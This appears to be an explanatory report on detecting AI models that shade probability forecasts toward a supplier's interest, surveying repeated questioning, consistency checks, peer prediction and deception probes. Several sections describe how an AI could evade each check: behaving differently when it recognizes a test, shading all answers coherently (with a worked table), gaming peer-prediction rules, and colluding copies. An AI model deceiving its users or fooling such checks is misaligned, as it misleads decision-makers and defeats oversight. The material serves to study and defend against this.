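Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, asked models for probabilities in 36 scenarios, to which they could add relevant evidence, pressure from someone such as a manager or customer, or both. Pressure moved the probabilities of one small model, Qwen3-8B, by only 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance, but it clearly changed the model's recommendations for action. The probabilities of another small model, Llama3.1-8B, moved 8.6 points in the opposite direction to the pressure. A council that looked only for shifts towards the supplier's interest would miss that kind of reaction.

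### Separating shading from the effect of wording

Random variation between sessions is manageable. In Guo and Cui's tests, at least half of Qwen's probability answers were identical in all three repeats, while Llama's typically had a standard deviation of 0.12. Even with Llama's variation, the council could reliably detect a difference of 0.10 between two conditions using about 21 sessions per condition, or a difference of 0.05 using about 84, and it could run them all in an afternoon.

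Running more sessions doesn't remove the effect of a prompt's wording. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) described the same event to a model in two equivalent ways, and the model's probabilities differed by 0.06 on average. Sentences that hint at evidence can have a much larger effect. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents analysed identical data after reading one added sentence about earlier research. One agent reached a positive conclusion 32% of the time after a sceptical sentence and 61% of the time after an optimistic one. Similarly, an honest AI could infer that the wall is weak if its prompt mentions that the construction firm is eager to bid.

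The neutral prompt needs to be written as carefully as the prompt that includes the stake. Guo and Cui found that pressure shifted Qwen's recommendations relative to an inert message, but not relative to a message that encouraged the model to weigh the evidence.

Reversing the stake helps separate the effect of mentioning a stake from the effect of its direction. Suppose the AI reports 0.40 with no stake, 0.55 when told that its supplier gains from a high forecast, and 0.45 when told that the supplier gains from a low one. Mentioning a stake raises the report by 0.10 on average, and the direction of the stake moves it a further 0.05 up or down, which is the only part that looks like shading. The council should also average over several wordings of each prompt.

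### What the AI can hide from repeated questions

An AI that recognizes the test can report 0.40 every time and exaggerate only on the real question. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it studied represents tests and ordinary use differently somewhere in its internal states. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Recognizing a test doesn't always change behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that when behaviour does change, it can get worse as well as better, because a model may think that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

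The council can avoid the problem by running, say, a hundred sessions with different stated rules, drawing one by lot, and pooling the AI's answer from that session under the rule it was given. The small chance that a session will be drawn doesn't change the AI's best report, because it shrinks the gain or loss from every report in the same proportion.

A slant from training is harder to find because the council controls only its own part of the prompt. If the construction firm trained its AI to overstate flood risks, or gave it instructions the council can't see, the AI may report 0.60 in every session. A steady report is therefore only weak evidence of honesty, even though a report that changes with the stake is strong evidence of shading.

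### Whether related answers fit together

If the AI says 0.85 when the council asks whether the river will overtop the wall, and 0.60 in another session when it asks whether the wall will hold the river back, the council can tell before any flood that at least one answer is wrong. If the two numbers were prices, a bettor could sell a one-dollar bet on each outcome, collect $1.45, and pay out $1 whatever happened. Economists call such a guaranteed profit a Dutch book, and a set of probabilities allows one exactly when no single probability distribution fits them all.

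Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks of whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to one, and the probability of two events both happening can't exceed the probability of either. A forecaster fails a check if its answers are at least as inconsistent as giving an event 0.5 and its negation 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of questions from forecasting sites and 52% of questions based on news articles.

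Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 newer models about stock returns, one question per session, and calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. It ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The flood example above would yield 22.5 cents. The method also works for distant events. For returns on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, the guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B was 0.7–0.8 cents.

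The questions have to go into separate sessions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock into one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency almost vanished, presumably because the model could make its answers consistent with each other.

Honest models fail these checks too, so a failure doesn't prove shading. Li and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities, and found that its probabilities for a statement and its negation missed adding up to one by an average of 0.064. Random variation between repeated answers explains only 0.013 of that. Andrews and Sarkar found that answers also became less consistent when the person asking made an irrelevant remark about having a tenth of their savings in the company, although the model had nothing to gain. A gap of 0.45 on the flood question would stand out against an average error of 0.064, but a gap of 0.05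 would not.

### Shading that passes every check

An AI that shades only the answer it expects to matter will contradict itself, but it can avoid this by shading all its answers together. In the next table, the AI believes that the upstream dam has a 0.10 chance of failing and that the river has a 0.40 chance of overtopping the wall, and it wants the council to believe that the chance of overtopping is 0.60.

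| Event | Belief | Shades only the flood question | Shades everything to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| River overtops the wall | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| River doesn't overtop the wall | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.400 |
| Dam fails | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.133 |
| Dam fails and river overtops the wall | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.120 |
| Dam fails or river overtops the wall, or both | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.613 |

In the middle column, the probabilities of a flood and of no flood add up to 1.20, and a flood is rated more likely than "dam failure or flood". The last column, by contrast, is a valid probability distribution. The AI produced it by multiplying its real probability for each outcome with a flood by 1.5 and for each outcome without one by two-thirds.

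*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) describes a test for agents that see their peers' probabilities. The tester asks the opposite question and subtracts each peer's number from one. A belief-driven AI can pass this test without planning to. On the flood panel, the AI reports 0.85 for a flood when the forecasts are pooled by the mean. If the council asks about "no flood" instead, the humans' numbers add up to 5.25 and the AI's target is 0.60. Its best report is then 9 × 0.60 − 5.25 = 0.15, which adds up to one with the 0.85 it reported for a flood.

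*Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that developers can also train models to be consistent. This needn't make the models honest or even accurate. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything passes several of their consistency checks. When they adjusted a forecaster's answers to pass particular checks, its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

The checks are still useful because an AI that wants to pass them has to misreport more of its forecasts. The AI in the last column also had to raise its estimate for the dam, and an engineer could dispute that estimate. If the council also asks about the highest water level this winter, the AI must either shade that forecast, which will resolve in months, or report it honestly and have it look oddly low beside its ten-year figure.

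### Paying experts according to one another's answers

Some payment schemes score an expert's answer against the answers of other experts instead of the outcome. One is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Suppose three of nine experts say the river will overtop the wall, but everyone predicted that only 20% would. "Yes" is more common than predicted, so experts who gave that answer earn ln(0.333/0.20), or 0.51. "No" is less common than predicted, so experts who gave that answer earn ln(0.667/0.80), or −0.18. Experts also earn more for predicting the shares accurately.

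Experts do best by answering honestly because they treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who has seen a crack in the wall expects more "yes" answers than one who hasn't, and so expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. A related rule picks the surprisingly popular answer, here "yes", even though most experts said "no".

*Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Kong, 2024) applies the idea to probabilities. Suppose one forecaster says 70% and expects the other to say 30%, while the other says 30% and expects the first to say 30% too. If one of them knows everything the other does and more, it must be the first, because that forecaster foresaw the disagreement, so the right forecast is 70%. Without their predictions of each other's forecasts, no pooling rule could identify the better-informed forecaster.

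This rule is dangerous when an expert has a stake. To get a forecast of 0.60, the construction firm's AI can report 0.60 and correctly predict that the hydrologist will say 0.30. Under the rule, the AI then wrongly counts as the better-informed expert, and the pooled forecast becomes 0.60. A plain average of the two reports would have given 0.45.

### Why an outside stake breaks the guarantee

Peer prediction pays experts for agreeing with a randomly chosen colleague. To stop everyone from giving the most common answer, *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) pays more for agreement on rare answers. Suppose 20% of past inspections of walls like this one found a crack. Two inspectors who both report a crack each earn 1/0.2 = 5 units, and two who both report no crack each earn 1/0.8 = 1.25 units.

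An inspector who found no crack might think there is a 0.125 chance that a colleague will report one. An honest report then earns an average of 0.875 × 1.25 = 1.09 units, while claiming a crack earns 0.125 × 5 = 0.63. If a unit is worth $1,000, the lie costs about $470. That is enough to keep an inspector honest if they care only about the payment, but a construction firm that expects to earn $1 million from the barrier will accept the loss.

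Accuracy payments have the same weakness, but peer payments have another. Honesty is the best strategy only if the others are honest too, even for an expert who cares only about the payment. Until the organiser updated the 20% figure, inspectors who all agreed to report a crack regardless of what they saw would each earn 5 units, compared with an average of 1.38 for honest reports. Faltings and colleagues therefore assume that experts don't collude. They also assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs and takes part only once. Three copies of one AI might coordinate without exchanging a message, by reasoning in the same way.

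*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, and reports that the method resists deception without needing a stronger model as judge. Its guarantees cover a model that deceives alone, but not several models that collude. Peer prediction is more promising in training than in a council chamber, because the developer can make the peer score the model's main reward, whereas the council can't take away the construction firm's contract.

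The surprisingly popular rule works less well with models than with people. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove that, under their assumptions, the rule is on average no better than a majority vote among language models. They think this is because it corrects a bias of human crowds, which tend to underestimate how many people will give the right answer. They propose an inverse version that uses the models' past patterns of agreement and beats majority voting on several datasets. The inverse version needs no known outcomes, but it is a method for pooling honest answers and wouldn't expose models that all lean the same way.

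### Reading the model's internal states

A probe is a small statistical classifier that looks for a pattern in the numbers a model computes while it reads or writes. Researchers train it on examples labelled honest or deceptive, then test it on new ones. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but they were 70–80% accurate on models with more than 7 billion and over 90% accurate on versions trained to reason.

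Many studies report a score called AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites early probes that scored 0.96–0.999 and later tests, on models under training pressure or told to deceive, that averaged about 0.37. A score below 0.5 means that the probe ranked honest examples above deceptive ones more often than the reverse. The paper attributes the low scores to the training examples. If the true answer was always the instructed answer in those examples, the probe may have learned to recognize the instructed answer instead of the true one, and so would fail when a model is instructed to lie.

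A probe with a high AUROC can also have a poor detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified statements on transcripts of Gemini agents and reported an AUROC of 0.979. But the probe caught only 56.8% of the cases when its threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to give them on 1%. If these rates held for a council that received 1,000 reports, 50 of them shaded, the probe would flag about 28 shaded reports and 19 honest ones at the 2% setting, and about nine of each at the 1% setting.

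The probe in that test read the internal states of a different, open model as that model processed the transcripts. This is useful if the supplier won't share its own model, but such a probe can presumably detect only deception that leaves some trace in the text, and a bare report of 0.85 may leave none.

No single probe seems to work for every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the instructions in the system prompt explained 70.6% of the differences in their performance. Probes matched to a particular kind of deception did much better than the best all-purpose probe. A council would therefore want a probe trained on shaded forecasts, but the error rates above are for false statements and deceptive arguments.

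Work on internal probabilities is less advanced. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a probe to estimate degrees of belief. In every model and subject area, the estimates met all four of the paper's consistency conditions in at most 0.206% of the pairs tested, though the conditions had to hold almost exactly, so small errors counted as failures. Yang and Yeung located the parts of a small model's internal state linked to its answer, its caveats and its stated confidence. Replacing the part for the answer strongly changed the answer, but replacing the part for confidence hardly changed the stated confidence.

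The probabilities a model computes for its next word aren't conclusive evidence of what it believes. Li and colleagues compared the probability that Qwen3.8-27B gave to the word "yes" with the probability it wrote out when asked. For a statement and its negation, the next-word probabilities added up to 0.74 on average and the written ones to 1.05, whereas consistent probabilities would add up to 1. If a council found that a model's next-word probability was 0.40 and its reported probability was 0.85, it would still have to show that 0.40 was the model's belief.

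### Choosing among the methods

Repeated questioning suits the council best because it applies directly to probabilities and needs only ordinary access to the AI. It can also catch shading that consistency checks miss. An AI can shade its answers so that they agree with each other under any one condition, but the whole set should still move when the stake changes. The council could ask about the dam, the winter water level and the flood under each condition and look for a shift in all three.

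| Method | What the council needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questioning | Fresh sessions, several wordings, and stakes it can change | Slants from training or hidden instructions, and an AI that recognizes the test |
| Consistency checks | Linked questions in separate sessions | Shading that fits together |
| Peer methods | Several independent experts who care mostly about the payment | Large outside stakes, collusion, and errors the experts share |
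| Internal probes | A model whose internal states it can read, and labelled examples of the same kind of deception | Many cases when false alarms must be rare, and possibly most shaded probabilities |
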